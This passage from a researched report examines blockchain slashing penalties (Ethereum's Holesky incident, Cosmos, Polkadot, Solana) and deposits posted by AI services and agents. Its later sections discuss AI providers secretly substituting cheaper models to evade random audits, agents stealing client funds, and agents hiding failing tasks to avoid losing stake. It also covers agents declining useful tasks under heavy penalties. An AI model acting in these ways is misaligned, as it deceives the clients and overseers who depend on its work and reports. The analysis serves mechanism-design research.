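Because the score keeps rising, the total loss grows roughly with the square of the time a validator is absent. A validator with 32 ETH that misses every vote loses about 0.05 ETH in the first day, 2.3 ETH in a week and 8.2 ETH in two weeks.

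The leak is meant to restore finality when many validators have disappeared. If 60% of the stake is voting and 40% is absent, the voters are short of the two-thirds needed to finalise the chain. After just under two weeks, the absent validators have lost a quarter of their stake, which leaves them with 30% of the original total. The voters' 60% is then two-thirds of the remaining stake, so they can finalise the chain.

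A vote on one chain counts as an absence on the other, so the trapped validators were losing stake on the valid chain whether they kept voting for the invalid one or shut down. Switching to the valid chain would have exposed them to slashing, and slashed validators still lose stake to the inactivity leak. Because of the correlation penalty, each validator would have lost more by switching with others than by switching alone, and would have lost everything if a third of all stake had switched together. ChainSafe's shutdown helped keep the invalid chain from becoming final, but it too would have been expensive if the stake had been real money.

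#### Strain on the machines

The leak also made the network harder to repair by increasing the memory needed to follow the chain. Every machine that follows the chain stores its "state", a file of about 200 MB on Holesky that includes each validator's balance and inactivity score. Successive states are usually almost identical, so the Lighthouse program saves memory by storing the parts they share only once. It did not do this for inactivity scores, which hardly matter in normal conditions. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that during the leak, the penalty records added about 70 MB of new data to the state every epoch. The Lighthouse team later cut this to 4 MB.

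The loss of finality also strained storage and memory. Programs normally discard or compress old data once it is final, but they had to keep it, along with thousands of competing branches. Lighthouse's disk use grew from about 20 GB to more than 1 TB on some machines. Its memory cache could hold 256 states. *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, a collection of accounts from the software teams, puts each state at about 180 MB during the incident, so a full cache could need up to 46 GB. When a machine ran out of memory and crashed, its validators stopped voting, their scores rose further, and other machines had one fewer source to copy the valid chain from.

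Better software can avoid much of this. The Nimbus team, which makes another voting program, reported no trouble with memory or disk space. But the Lighthouse team warned that small stakers with modest hardware would probably drop out in a similar emergency. A penalty for absence could then fall mainly on people who want to take part but whose machines cannot handle the load.

### Was the slashing rule at fault?

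A configuration error split the chain, not the slashing rule. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) says the error was specific to the test networks and would not have occurred on the main one. The split became a crisis because so much of the stake depended on programs with the same fault. Feist (2022), in *Run the majority client at your own peril*, had warned that a chain split is much worse when more than two-thirds of the stake runs the faulty program. The Eth2 Book's *Diversity* chapter recommends that no program run more than a third of validators, and notes that Ethereum's penalties encourage operators to choose less common software.

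ChainSafe had used Geth for all its Holesky validators, and afterwards planned to spread them evenly across all five programs. Using several programs would have helped only if some validators ran Erigon or Reth, so an operator who had divided its validators among Geth, Nethermind and Besu would still have been wrong on every machine.

There is also a good reason to penalise validators for changing sides. If they could switch without penalty, an attacker with enough stake could make a payment final on one chain, collect the goods, and then help to finalise another chain on which the payment never happened. Eth2 Book describes the rule as putting a known price on reversing finality. On Holesky the invalid chain had never become final, so the validators that switched were not reversing finality. But the rule depends only on the two conflicting votes, and an honest correction produces the same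 evidence as an attack. An AI agent faces a similar problem if its operator penalises every contradiction between its reports, since correcting an earlier mistake is then penalised as heavily as lying.

The immediate obstacle to the Holesky repair was slashing-protection software that refused to sign, along with instructions to leave it that way. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* blames "fear of slashing", but Holesky's tokens were worthless, so the incident does not show that fear of losing money kept validators from helping. The obstacle was still a side effect of the penalty, because operators install this software to avoid slashing on the main network. The operator of an AI agent could create the same obstacle by blocking every action that might bring a fine, without a tested way to lift the block in an emergency. On Ethereum's main network, operators would face both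 the software block and the prospect of a real loss, so a repair there would probably be harder than it was on Holesky.

### What changed afterwards

Holesky never fully recovered. About a million validators had left or were waiting to leave, and the network released only eight per epoch, a rate at which a million exits take about 18 months. ethPandaOps, the team that runs Ethereum's test infrastructure, estimated in *Holesky path forward* that the queue would not clear until June 2026. Developers opened a replacement called Hoodi in March 2025, and Beiko (2025) announced in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* that support for Holesky would end that September.

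Most of the technical changes addressed the original error and the difficulty of recovering from it. Beiko and Havel describe a new check that lets operators confirm a program's network settings before an upgrade, and tools for starting a machine from a recent checkpoint that is not yet final. Several programs can now reject a specified invalid block and every block built on it. Developers also agreed to practise handling long periods without finality, and EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Execution (ACDE) Call #219* reports on a recovery exercise on a later test network.

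None of the remedies in the post-mortem changes the rule against conflicting votes. EtherWorld mentions a suggested grace period, during which validators could rejoin after a network failure without immediate risk of slashing. This would have helped on Holesky, but an attacker could use the same period to vote for both chains when the network is least able to resist.

The forum post on the trapping property proposes preventing the trap instead. Several operators running different programs would share control of each validator, and the validator would stop voting if the operators disagreed about which checkpoints were justified. It could still help to justify an invalid chain but would not vote to finalise it, so it could later switch chains without being slashed. If such validators held more than a third of the stake, no disputed chain could become final until people had agreed which chain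 was right. The validators would still lose money to the inactivity leak while they waited.

*EIP-8045* (D'Amato and Busa, 2025) proposed a narrower change, under which Ethereum would stop choosing slashed validators to propose blocks. Under the existing rules, a slashed validator can still be chosen, but the network rejects its block and the slot stays empty. If a third of validators had been slashed, about a third of slots would produce nothing, just when the network needed blocks to recover. The Lodestar team cited the Holesky rescue when it backed the change in ChainSafe's *Lodestar's Proposal for Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade (EIP-7732 & FOCIL)*. In Sigma Prime's *Glamsterdam EIP Preferences*, the Lighthouse team opposed including the change in Glamsterdam, warning that the upgrade's existing workload would probably leave development teams at capacity.

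## How other networks limit, review or omit slashing

Ethereum slashes validators automatically, and its rules provide no way to cancel the penalty. Other networks tolerate small faults, let people review a slash before it becomes final, or never take stake. Alston and colleagues compared these arrangements in their 2025 survey, which began with the 100 largest cryptocurrencies and added a few smaller networks with unusual penalties.

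### What large networks penalise

As on Ethereum, the main offences are signing contradictory blocks or votes, and being offline. Some networks also penalise leaving transactions out of a block. The offender may lose a fixed sum, a percentage of its stake, future rewards or its place as a validator. A validator that loses its place can also lose its vote on changes to the network's rules.

On most networks, software detects the offence and imposes the penalty. Alston and colleagues call a penalty conditional if it depends on what other validators did at about the same time, as Ethereum's correlation penalty does. They call it discretionary if people start the case or set the amount, which is rare.

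| | Double signing | Downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with a percentage penalty | 75 | 79 |
| Most common range | 4–6% of stake (63 networks) | up to 0.25% of stake (65 networks) |
| 40th percentile in dollars | $11.36 | $0.01 |
| 80th percentile in dollars | $5,428.80 | $73.65 |
| Largest in dollars | $375,600 | $6,180 |

Where the penalty is a percentage, the dollar amounts are for a validator with the smallest stake its network allows, so larger validators would lose more.

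The percentages cluster partly because networks copy one another. Many use a software kit from Cosmos, a family of networks whose standard penalty for double signing is 5%. The agreement among 63 networks is therefore weak evidence that 5% is the right amount. Alston and colleagues suggest that the exact figure may matter less than whether validators expect the network to enforce it, just as speed limits of 20 and 25 miles per hour can work equally well.

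More than a quarter of the networks in the survey's appendix, including Cardano, Avalanche and Tron, have no listed penalty for either offence. Some of them withhold rewards instead. Avalanche, for example, can reduce a validator's rewards if its uptime is less than 80% of other validators' (Oderbolz, Marosvölgyi and Hafner, 2024, *Towards an Optimal Staking Design*). An honest operator who makes a mistake therefore loses some income but keeps the deposit. An attacker also risks only a period's rewards, however much the attack might bring in.

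Individual entries in the survey may be wrong or out of date. Many networks document their penalties poorly, and the appendix still lists Ethereum's fine as 1 ETH, though the network had reduced it three months earlier.

### Cosmos: short and permanent exclusion

Helius' *Bringing Slashing to Solana* describes the standard Cosmos rules. A validator that signs two blocks at the same height loses 5% of its stake and can never return under the same identity, which Cosmos calls tombstoning. A validator that signs fewer than 5% of the last 10,000 blocks loses 0.01% of its stake and goes to "jail". On the main Cosmos network, it can rejoin after ten minutes.

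Operators lose no stake for short outages, because the downtime penalty applies only after a validator misses more than 9,500 blocks. For longer outages, the penalties discourage operators from starting backup machines, as Ethereum's old fine did, because double signing costs 500 times as much as downtime. Considering only these two penalties, starting a backup makes financial sense only if the risk of double signing is below 1 in 500, almost exactly the threshold on Ethereum in 2023.

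Helius reports 12,580 penalties on 57 Cosmos-based networks, of which 12,143 were for downtime and only 111 for double signing. An operator with $1 million staked pays $100 for downtime, and some operators accept this as the price of closing down. The large number of penalties is not a sign of failure if one validator's absence does as little harm as the small penalty implies.

Tombstoning permanently excludes a validator's key, but operators are pseudonymous, so a tombstoned one can start again with a new key and whatever stake it has left. It still loses its reputation and its delegators, the people who lend stake to a validator in return for a share of the rewards. An honest business that made one mistake may never win them back. Tombstoning can therefore do more harm to that business than to a cheat who staked only its own money and has no delegators to lose.

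Cosmos networks can change their penalties by vote. This lets them correct a penalty that proves too harsh, but Everstake, a staking company, warns institutions that the rules they accept today may not apply in two years.

### Polkadot, Q and the power to cancel

Polkadot's designers tried to size penalties to allow for honest mistakes. Web3 Foundation's *Slashing mechanisms*, a design document for the network, grades offences partly by how likely they are to happen in good faith. Most validators will eventually fail to respond, so for an isolated failure a validator loses at most 0.1% of its stake, or only its place as a validator. Isolated double signing belongs to a more serious grade, for conduct that may be innocent but shows bad practice. The document treats even a 1% slash as a strong punishment, because validator pools earned 10–20% a year.

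Polkadot slashes from 0.01% to 100% of a validator's stake, according to its *Offenses and Slashes*. Nominators, Polkadot's term for delegators, also lose a percentage of their stake, although staking reforms planned for 2026 may change this.

Polkadot's governance can also reverse a slash. Blockdaemon's *Polkadot Slashing* describes a 27-day grace period in which anyone who thinks a slash is wrong can ask for a reversal. Polkadot keeps the slashed tokens instead of destroying them, so they remain available for a refund. It used to send them to its treasury, but since March 2026 it has sent them to a separate pool.

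This evidence covers only the rules. To show that the grace period protects honest operators, researchers would need a list of slashes caused by software faults, with governance's decision on each and how long that decision took.

Polkadot can stop a dangerous validator from producing blocks without waiting for the slash. The main cost of the delay falls on people who have done nothing wrong, because a network that takes stake several weeks after an offence has to stop owners from withdrawing it in the meantime. Polkadot makes stakers wait 28 days to withdraw, the longest delay in a survey whose midpoint lies between 7 and 14 days. At the average reward of 14.3% a year that Oderbolz and colleagues report, 28 days without rewards costs a departing staker about 1.1% of its stake, eleven times the maximum slash for an isolated failure to respond. Only part of this cost comes from the review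 of penalties, because the wait has other purposes, such as preventing a sudden rush of withdrawals.

#### Who decides

In the Q network, a group of participants called root nodes decides whether to penalise a validator for an offence listed in the network's constitution. Root nodes apply for the role, often by revealing their identity and expertise. One root node proposes a slash, and the group then chooses the amount. Alston and colleagues found too few arrangements like this to compare the results with those of automatic systems.

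Symbiotic's *Demystifying Slashing* describes a narrower form of discretion. Symbiotic is a restaking system, in which the same stake can secure several services. After a service requests a slash, trusted "resolvers" have a set period to veto it if it looks unwarranted or accidental. The resolvers may be a large body of token holders or a few people who share control of an account. Corrupt root nodes on Q could spare a guilty operator or attack a competitor, but corrupt resolvers could only use the veto to spare a guilty operator.

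Much depends on the quality of the review, as the earlier economic model shows. Suppose again that an honest operator makes a profit of 10 and could gain another 40 from misconduct. Before any review, the network penalises 50% of misconduct and 5% of honest activity.

| What the reviewers cancel | Smallest penalty that deters misconduct | Largest penalty that honest operators will accept |
|---|---|---|
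| Nothing | 89 | 200 |
| 80% of wrongful penalties, 10% of deserved ones | 91 | 1,000 |
| Half of each | 178 | 400 |
| 20% of wrongful penalties, 80% of deserved ones | 667 | 250 |

Accurate reviewers protect honest operators and barely weaken deterrence. If reviewers cancel half of all penalties at random, a smaller penalty would achieve the same result. In the last row, where insiders protect their friends, no penalty works, because one large enough to deter misconduct would drive out honest operators. Operators may also distrust the reviewers before any case arises. Alston and colleagues see predictable automatic rules as one reason that strangers are willing to run a network together.

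### Solana: no automatic slashing

Solana, one of the largest staking networks, has operated since 2020 without automatic slashing. Everstake's *Is Slashing Coming to Solana?* (2026) confirmed that slashing was still inactive as of its last update in July. Everstake also did not expect Alpenglow, the voting system that Solana adopted on 21 October 2026, to introduce a penalty on stake.

Alpenglow did introduce a new fee for validators. Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026) explains that every validator pays 0.8 SOL, Solana's token, per epoch and sits out the next epoch if it cannot pay. An epoch now lasts about a day, so the fee comes to roughly 290 SOL a year regardless of the validator's size. An honest operator on Solana does not risk automatic slashing, but for a small one the fee may still be a greater obstacle than a rare penalty would be.

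The other validators can still punish an offender by agreeing to restart the network with a new version of the software that removes the offender's stake. Helius calls this "social slashing" and reports that it has never happened. Validators can consider the circumstances of each case, but they have to organise the response themselves, and the restart disrupts everyone who uses the network.

Solana also shows that an isolated mistake can do serious harm. In September 2022, one operator's main and backup machines ran at the same time under the same identity and produced conflicting blocks, which triggered an outage of the whole network. Developers fixed the fault, and the software now shuts a validator down if it detects a second copy. A large fine might have made the operator more careful, but the software change protects the network even from careless operators.

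#### The proposed penalty

Solana developers have split automatic slashing into two proposals. SIMD-0204 would record evidence that a validator had produced conflicting blocks, without taking any of its stake. Anza, which develops Solana's software, presents this proposal as the first step. SIMD-0212 would add the penalties and was still under discussion in mid-2026.

In the version Helius describes, the share of stake that each offender loses is

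(3 × (*V* − 0.01))²

where *V* is the share of all stake involved in violations. If *V* is below 1%, nobody loses anything. At 10%, each offender loses 7.3% of its stake, and when more than a third of all stake is involved, each offender loses everything. Without the 1% allowance, this is the squared formula that Ethereum's researchers considered and did not adopt.

Conflicting blocks count ten times toward the allowance, so a validator with more than 0.1% of all stake would exceed it alone. Solana had 654 validators when Alpenglow began, so the average one held about 0.15%. Such a validator would lose about 0.025% of its stake for an isolated duplicate block, or $250 on a stake of $1 million. Very small validators would pay nothing however often they misbehaved. This would weaken deterrence if a single validator can disrupt the network, as one did in 2022.

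Everstake describes another gap, the "desperado" case. A validator about to lose its whole stake has nothing more to lose, so it could keep voting until the end of the epoch. This is the problem of marginal deterrence that Stigler described. Removing the validator immediately would solve it, but removing validators with a third of all stake might leave the network unable to continue.

Most of the money at risk would belong to delegators who had broken no rule. Helius mentions a proposal to slash only the operator's own stake and return the delegators' stake to them. This would reduce delegators' risk, but it would also give them less reason to choose careful operators, and an operator with almost no stake of its own would have little to lose.

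### Does slashing keep validators away?

A larger penalty makes an attack more expensive for every validator that joins it, but it may also discourage honest operators from staking. Oderbolz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the quality of validators and the quantity of stake. If enough honest operators stay away, heavier slashing could make a network less secure.

Suppose that total stake is 900, that an attack needs a third of it, and that the network takes 10% of an attacker's stake. The attackers then lose 10% of 300, or 30. If the network doubles the penalty to 20% and total stake falls to 800, they lose 20% of 267, or 53. Their loss would shrink only if the higher penalty drove away more than half of the stake, leaving less than 450. But attackers also need to acquire less stake when the total is smaller, and the operators who leave may be the small, independent ones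 who make the network harder to capture.

The crucial quantity is the percentage change in stake for each 1% change in the penalty, which Oderbolz and colleagues call the "slashing elasticity of staking demand". They used weekly data from 2022 and 2023 to compare the share of tokens staked on networks that can take a validator's stake with the share on networks that cannot, which does not measure the elasticity directly. The weekly change in the staked share was 0.245 lower, apparently in percentage points, on networks with slashing. Because their model also includes a tendency for high shares to fall back, it implies that the staked share would eventually settle about three percentage points lower on a network with slashing.

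This is weak evidence, and Oderbolz and colleagues call their results preliminary. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the comparison covers six networks that differ in many other ways. The paper also lists Solana among the networks that take stake, although Solana had never done so. If the estimate used the same classification, correcting the error would leave three networks on each side and could change the result.

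How strongly participation responds to the size of penalties therefore remains unknown. To estimate this, researchers would need networks that changed the size of their penalties and little else. Ethereum cut its penalties in 2025, but the same upgrade let validators merge, so the effect of the cut can't be isolated. Ethereum's growth does show that slashing doesn't necessarily keep most people away.

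#### The danger of having no penalty

Slashing could also attract honest operators, who may not want to stake on a network that is easy to attack. The strongest argument for slashing concerns bribery. a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* explains it, and *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) gives a formal version.

In a hypothetical network without slashing, 300 validators each have a stake of 100 and a normal reward of 5. A briber needs a third of them and offers each validator 6 if the attack fails or 1 if it succeeds. A successful attack would make the network's token worthless.

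- If the attack fails, a validator that took the bribe keeps its stake and receives 6 instead of 5.
- If the attack succeeds, everyone's stake is worthless, but a validator that took the bribe has 1 and the others have nothing.

Accepting the bribe pays better in both cases, so the attack succeeds. The briber pays 100 validators 1 each to defeat a network with 30,000 at stake. The fall in the token's value deters no one because it hurts honest and dishonest validators equally.

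With slashing, the honest validators keep their stakes on the version of the record that survives, and those that took the bribe lose theirs. So the briber must now offer each bribed validator more than 100, for a total of at least 10,000, or a third of all stake.

The argument assumes that validators care only about money, trust the briber to pay, and risk neither a lawsuit nor damage to their reputation. Deb and colleagues work at EigenLabs, which develops a restaking system that relies on slashing, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. a16z crypto accepts that known and regulated operators may protect a small network in other ways, and that a credible threat of social slashing would deter bribery as effectively as an automatic rule.

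The bribery argument is about attacks that involve a third of all stake. It does not support large penalties for isolated faults, for which a16z crypto recommends leniency. A network can therefore keep penalties small unless many validators offend together, which would address much of the concern about entry without making bribery cheap. This would not protect honest validators from a fault in widely used software, such as the one on Holesky.

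### Do networks without slashing have more misconduct?

The available data cannot show whether larger penalties make offences rarer. Alston and colleagues found that few networks have a public tracker of penalties, and that the existing trackers are not good enough to test this. A network without slashing has no penalties to count, so Solana's record of zero slashings does not show how often its validators broke the rules.

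Counts from networks with slashing are also hard to compare. The 111 double-signing penalties on Cosmos-based networks come from 57 networks with different histories and numbers of validators. Ethereum's count also includes conflicting votes. Operators may choose networks whose rules suit them, so a difference in misconduct could come from the operators rather than the penalty.

Solana could provide a better test if it records conflicting blocks for some months before it introduces penalties, because researchers could then compare the number of offences before and after. The public record might also make operators more careful, because delegators could see who had offended. In that case, the comparison would measure only the added effect of the financial penalty.

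### Rules and judgement for AI agents

Double signing suits automatic penalties because two conflicting signatures prove what the validator did. Inactivity is more ambiguous. In a talk summarised in Solana Compass' *Scale or Die at Accelerate 2025*, the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden explained that when a network stalls, it is hard to tell validators that refused to take part from those whose messages did not arrive. He thought automatic slashing might be too aggressive in such cases and preferred to give the evidence to a committee.

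AI agents will often be harder still to judge, because their operators want them to use discretion. Alston and colleagues give the example of an investment agent that finds a very profitable short sale, a bet that a price will fall. The trade might damage the client's other investments, expose the client to legal action or conflict with their moral values. Nobody could list every such trade in advance, and a loss on the trade would not show whether the agent had misbehaved.

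Penalising every loss would punish reasonable decisions, and operators might respond by forbidding any trade that risks a loss. Penalising only breaches of written rules would miss harmful trades that the rules allow. Alston and colleagues expect that trying to penalise only bad intentions would produce both false positives and false negatives.

Some misconduct by agents leaves proof as clear as a double signature. An agent might sign contracts to sell the same item to two buyers, or spend more than its authorised limit. Automatic penalties could work for these acts, with human review for disputed judgements. Even then, the threat of a penalty may affect only the operator. Alston and colleagues mention an AI agent that accumulated enough ether to become an Ethereum validator, but they argue that an agent has no reason to avoid losing money unless its objective gives it one.

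## Deposits posted by AI services and agents

Some services that sell answers from AI models now require their providers to post a deposit, or stake. A customer who pays for a large model usually can't tell whether the provider ran it or substituted a smaller, cheaper one. A cryptographic proof would show which model ran, but producing one costs far more than running the model. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses a cheaper safeguard based on random checks.

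The provider locks a stake, answers queries and collects a fee for each one. For a small random share of queries, a verifier runs the query again on the model the customer paid for. If the answers disagree, the network slashes the provider. Cheating on a single query does not pay if

*cαS* ≥ Δ

- *S* is the provider's stake.
- *c* is the probability that the network audits a query.
- *α* is the fraction of the stake that the provider loses when it fails an audit.
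- Δ is what the provider saves on each query by running the cheaper model.

The left side is the expected penalty for cheating once. Suppose the fee is 1 cent, the cheaper model saves 0.25 cents, the network audits one query in 100, and a failed audit costs 20% of the stake. The stake must then be at least 0.25/(0.01 × 0.20) cents, which is $1.25, or 125 times the fee.

Shang and colleagues describe three services built this way, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS, as deployed. According to the white papers and documentation they draw on, the services audit 0.5–1% of queries and slash 10–25% of the stake. They report no case of any of the three slashing a provider. Whether any AI service has ever done so is an open question, and published settings cannot show how often services slash honest providers by mistake.

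### Cheating more than once

The usual condition applies to one query at a time. In the example, a provider that cheats on 10,000 queries saves $25 and cannot lose more than its $1.25 stake. Each failed audit takes 20% of the remaining stake, so the penalty shrinks from 25 cents to 20 and then to 16, while the saving on each query stays the same.

Shang and colleagues show that deterring a provider that cheats in every round takes a larger stake:

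*S* ≥ Δ/(*cα*) + Δ*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

*δ* is the weight a provider gives to the next round compared with the current one, which mostly reflects the chance that it will still be in business. The added term is the value of all future savings from cheating. In the example, it raises the required stake from 125 times the fee to about 130 times when *δ* is 0.95, and to 175 times when *δ* is 0.995.

The paper treats a round as one day, puts *δ* between 0.92 and 0.98, and calculates that cheating would raise a provider's profit by 1.5–8% at the three services. These percentages are weak evidence of a flaw in the services, because the formula behind them applies only when the stake is just large enough to deter a single cheat, and the paper puts typical stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward. A stake of about 820 times the reward would be enough to deter repeated cheating across the range of settings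 the paper gives for deployed services.

Typical stakes could be far too small, however, if each query counts as a round, which fits the way the network selects audits. A provider that expects to answer 10,000 more queries would then need a stake of about 2,600 times the fee, and one that expects to answer a million would need 250,000 times the fee.

Networks can also expel a provider whose stake falls below a minimum. If the minimum in the example is 10% of the original stake, a provider that always cheats is expelled after 11 failed audits, or about 1,100 queries. By then it has saved $2.75 by cheating and lost $1.14 of its stake. Expulsion also ends its future business, which strongly deters cheating unless the provider can return under another name with a new deposit. Shang and colleagues find that expulsion makes almost no difference, but in their calculation it takes 1,000 to 10,000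 rounds. At one round a day, even 1,000 rounds is nearly three years.

### Taking the whole stake

If the network takes the entire stake after one failed audit, the simple condition is enough. A cheating provider loses both its deposit and its place in the network, so it cannot keep cheating with less and less to lose. In Shang and colleagues' simulation, full slashing left every kind of cheating provider 84–87% worse off than an honest one.

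Audits of AI models can fail even when the provider is honest. Different hardware may round numbers differently, so an honest provider and an honest verifier can get different answers from the same model. Under full slashing, an honest provider loses its whole stake with each false alarm. Shang and colleagues cite this as one reason deployed systems take only part of the stake.

They do not measure the damage, because the audits in their simulation never make mistakes. Suppose instead that audits wrongly fail honest work one time in 1,000. With 1% of queries audited, an honest provider would face one false alarm per 100,000 queries on average, and one that answers a million queries would almost certainly face at least one.

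Full slashing allows a smaller deposit. In the example, a 25-cent stake would satisfy the condition, and a false alarm would then cost an honest provider 25 cents, the same as a 20% slash of a $1.25 stake. Most of the harm to the provider would come from losing its place. But if a network introduced full slashing and kept stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee, a single false alarm would cost the provider $10 to $100 on a query that earned 1 cent.

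#### Using the provider's record

Shang and colleagues propose a middle course in which the penalty depends on the provider's history. The network audits a provider more often if its answers look unusual, its response times or prompt lengths change, or it disagrees with other providers. The percentage of the stake that the network slashes rises with the estimated probability that the provider is a cheat. Part of the stake also stays at risk for 200 rounds after the provider asks to withdraw it.

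In a deliberately difficult test, the most profitable steady cheating strategy raised profits by 6.2% under this scheme, compared with 9.4% and 13.6% under two simpler rules. With a basic slash of 20%, the gain was 2.9%, and cheating before leaving the network brought no clear profit. A 30% basic slash removed the gain from steady cheating. The simulation is the main evidence that the scheme works, but Shang and colleagues also tested its warning signal on real models. In all nine pairings of a Qwen2.5 model with a compressed or smaller version, the signal grew stronger as the substitute supplied a larger share of the answers.

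The scheme could be hard on honest providers because it treats a failed audit as proof of cheating. After one failure, the estimated probability that the provider is a cheat rises to 100%, and under the paper's formula, clean audits can never lower it. With the suggested settings, an honest provider would lose a little over 20% of its stake at the first false alarm and 50% at every later one. A provider whose customers began sending longer prompts might also face more audits, and therefore more false alarms.

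### Agents with reputations

An agent that sells its services directly to clients can lose its reputation as well as its deposit. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that chooses in each period between working honestly and running off with its clients' money. They find that a deposit discourages theft but also makes honest work more expensive, because the agent can't use the deposited money elsewhere.

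Their baseline values give a simple example. Clients entrust $1,000 to the agent, which could steal $700 of it or earn an honest fee of $60. Starting again under a new name costs $50. Suppose that locking up money costs the agent 5% of the stake per period. Looking only at the current period, and ignoring the cost of doing the work, the stake must be $621 to make theft no better than honesty:

- Theft brings in 700 − 621 − 50, or $29.
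- Honest work brings in 60 − 31, also $29.

Locking up the deposit costs the agent half of its fee for honest work, even though nobody has wrongly penalised it. If locking up money cost only 1%, a deposit of $596 would be enough and would cost the agent $6. Gatta and colleagues therefore suggest paying a return on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses.

An agent that values its future business may need a smaller deposit, because theft would cost it that business. But a good reputation also attracts more money to steal. In the version of the model where reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if

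share of the money that the agent can steal × (1 − *β*) > fee rate,

where *β* is the weight the agent gives to the next period. With a stealable share of 70% and a fee of 6%, a better reputation reduces the temptation at *β* = 0.95 but increases it at *β* = 0.9.

Larger deposits can also lower the quality of honest work. When an agent must lock up more money to serve each client, additional clients are less profitable, so the agent has less reason to work hard for good reviews. Gatta and colleagues conclude that the deposit should be no larger than needed to prevent theft.

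#### Over-staking

Gatta and colleagues assume throughout that locking up the stake costs less than the fee. They call the opposite case "over-staking", suggest it could be self-defeating, and leave it for future work.

In the example, if locking up money costs 10% per period and the stake is $640, an honest agent pays $64 to earn $60 and loses $4 each period. A thief still makes $10 (700 − 640 − 50), so thieves would have a reason to join while honest agents would leave. Raising the stake above $650 would make theft unprofitable too, but honest agents would still have no reason to take part. The deposit therefore violates the economic model's participation constraint even with no false positives.

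#### What ERC-8004 provides

Reputation deters an agent only if it cannot easily start again under a new name. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for agents on Ethereum, offers a common way to record identities and reputations. Gatta and colleagues describe its three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a token, linked to a description of what the agent does and the blockchain address that controls it.
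- The reputation registry lets clients post public feedback, but each marketplace decides how to turn the feedback into a score.
- The validation registry stores outside evidence about an agent, such as a cryptographic proof of its work.

The standard's description includes no compulsory deposit or slashing rule, so a marketplace that wants either would have to add it. The standard also does not tie an agent to a verified person or company. An operator can therefore abandon an agent with bad reviews and register another, but would have to build a new reputation.

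A draft companion standard, ERC-8183, uses the client's money instead of the agent's. The client pays into escrow in advance, and an evaluator releases the payment to the agent or refunds it. The agent risks its fee and the cost of its work but has no capital locked up. This suits jobs where the worst outcome is poor work, but it gives no protection if the agent also controls the client's funds.

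### Losing the stake for a failed task

Failure is harder to penalise fairly than theft, because an honest agent can fail at a difficult task. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an economy in which agents bid for tasks and lock up money as a stake until their work passes verification. The agents' human owners bear the penalties, which rise from a warning to the loss of stake and then to a freeze on the agent.

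If a failed task could cost an agent its full stake, agents might avoid hard tasks. Suppose a task is worth 150 to the client, pays 100 and costs the agent 20 to attempt, and that a failed attempt does the client 50 of harm. The task is worth attempting if the chance of success is above 35%. Whether an agent will accept it depends on the penalty:

| Penalty for failure | Lowest chance of success the agent will accept |
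|---|---|
| 50, equal to the harm | 47% |
| Full stake of 300, if half of all failures count as the agent's fault | 68% |
| Full stake of 300, if every failure counts as the agent's fault | 80% |

If agents lose their full stake for every failure, they will turn down useful tasks with a 47% to 80% chance of success. A higher price would not always make these tasks worth taking. For a task with a 70% chance of success, the agent would need a payment of 157 to break even, which is more than the task is worth to the client.

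The effect of such a large penalty therefore depends on how well the system can tell bad luck from fault, and the two are hardest to tell apart on difficult tasks. An agent that sees a mission failing also has a reason to hide the problem as long as it can, since admitting fault would cost it the full stake.

Ruan and Zhang's condition for deterring misconduct compares the deposit an agent can expect to lose with the profit from cheating, and has no term for honest failures. The initial warning could spare an honest agent whose first failure was bad luck. AgentCity is a proposal with a planned simulation, so there is no market data on which tasks agents would refuse.

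*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes capping what an agent can lose. Three tests measure how reliably the agent follows instructions, resists false information and responds to ethical objections. The agent's weakest result determines its tier, and the total penalties on its current contracts cannot exceed that tier's limit. The cap protects an honest agent from ruin, but it also limits how much work the agent can take on.

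Baxi also restricts the economy to tasks whose results software can check. That would avoid many disputes about fault, but it excludes open-ended creative work and exploratory research.

### Ignoring small deviations

A penalty system can also protect honest participants by tolerating a normal level of error. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated marketplace where language models wrote product listings and often invented features. The platform could not check the products and relied only on complaints, some of which satisfied buyers had made by mistake. It penalized sellers by lowering their reputation, which reduced their sales, rather than by taking a deposit.

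The reduction in reputation was

*k*(1 + *λr*) × (*D* − *τ*), or zero if *D* is below *τ*

- *D* is the seller's complaint rate.
- *τ* is the tolerated complaint rate, which Yang and colleagues set at about 7.5% when 5% of satisfied buyers complained.
- *r* is the seller's reputation, from 0 to 1.
- *k* sets the overall severity.
- *λ*, about 3.6, makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because their buyers are less likely to notice a lie and complain.

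Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the tolerance and 91% under a flat penalty on every complaint. They kept 96% under three established methods of scoring reputation or detecting changes in complaints. The rule also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest sellers with all four language models tested. It protected buyers partly by cutting dishonest sellers' sales, because the penalty hardly changed what the models wrote until the researchers added a reminder each time a seller's reputation fell.

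A careful cheat can exploit the tolerance by keeping its complaint rate just below the limit. Yang and colleagues calculated that such a seller would mislead 2.3% of buyers under normal conditions. The figure rose to 12.5% when the false complaint rate quadrupled to 20%, and to 8.8% when only 30% of misled buyers complained. If complaints from misled buyers become almost as rare as false ones, the rule stops working. Language models told to exploit the tolerance invented so many features that they lost their reputations anyway.

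In these calculations, the platform adjusted the tolerance to match each false complaint rate. A platform that kept the tolerance at 7.5% while false complaints rose to 20% would penalise honest sellers heavily. Yang and colleagues propose estimating the normal rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints. This works only if enough sellers are close to honest.

The same idea could make audits of AI services safer for honest providers. Suppose 1% of audits of honest work fail. Over 100 audits, an honest provider has a 63% chance of at least one failure but only about a 0.05% chance of six or more, so a network that slashed providers only after a sixth failure would almost never penalise an honest one. A provider that cheated on every query would reach the limit after six audits, but one that cheated on 2% of queries would usually escape. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm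 occasional cheating does.

### One stake behind several services

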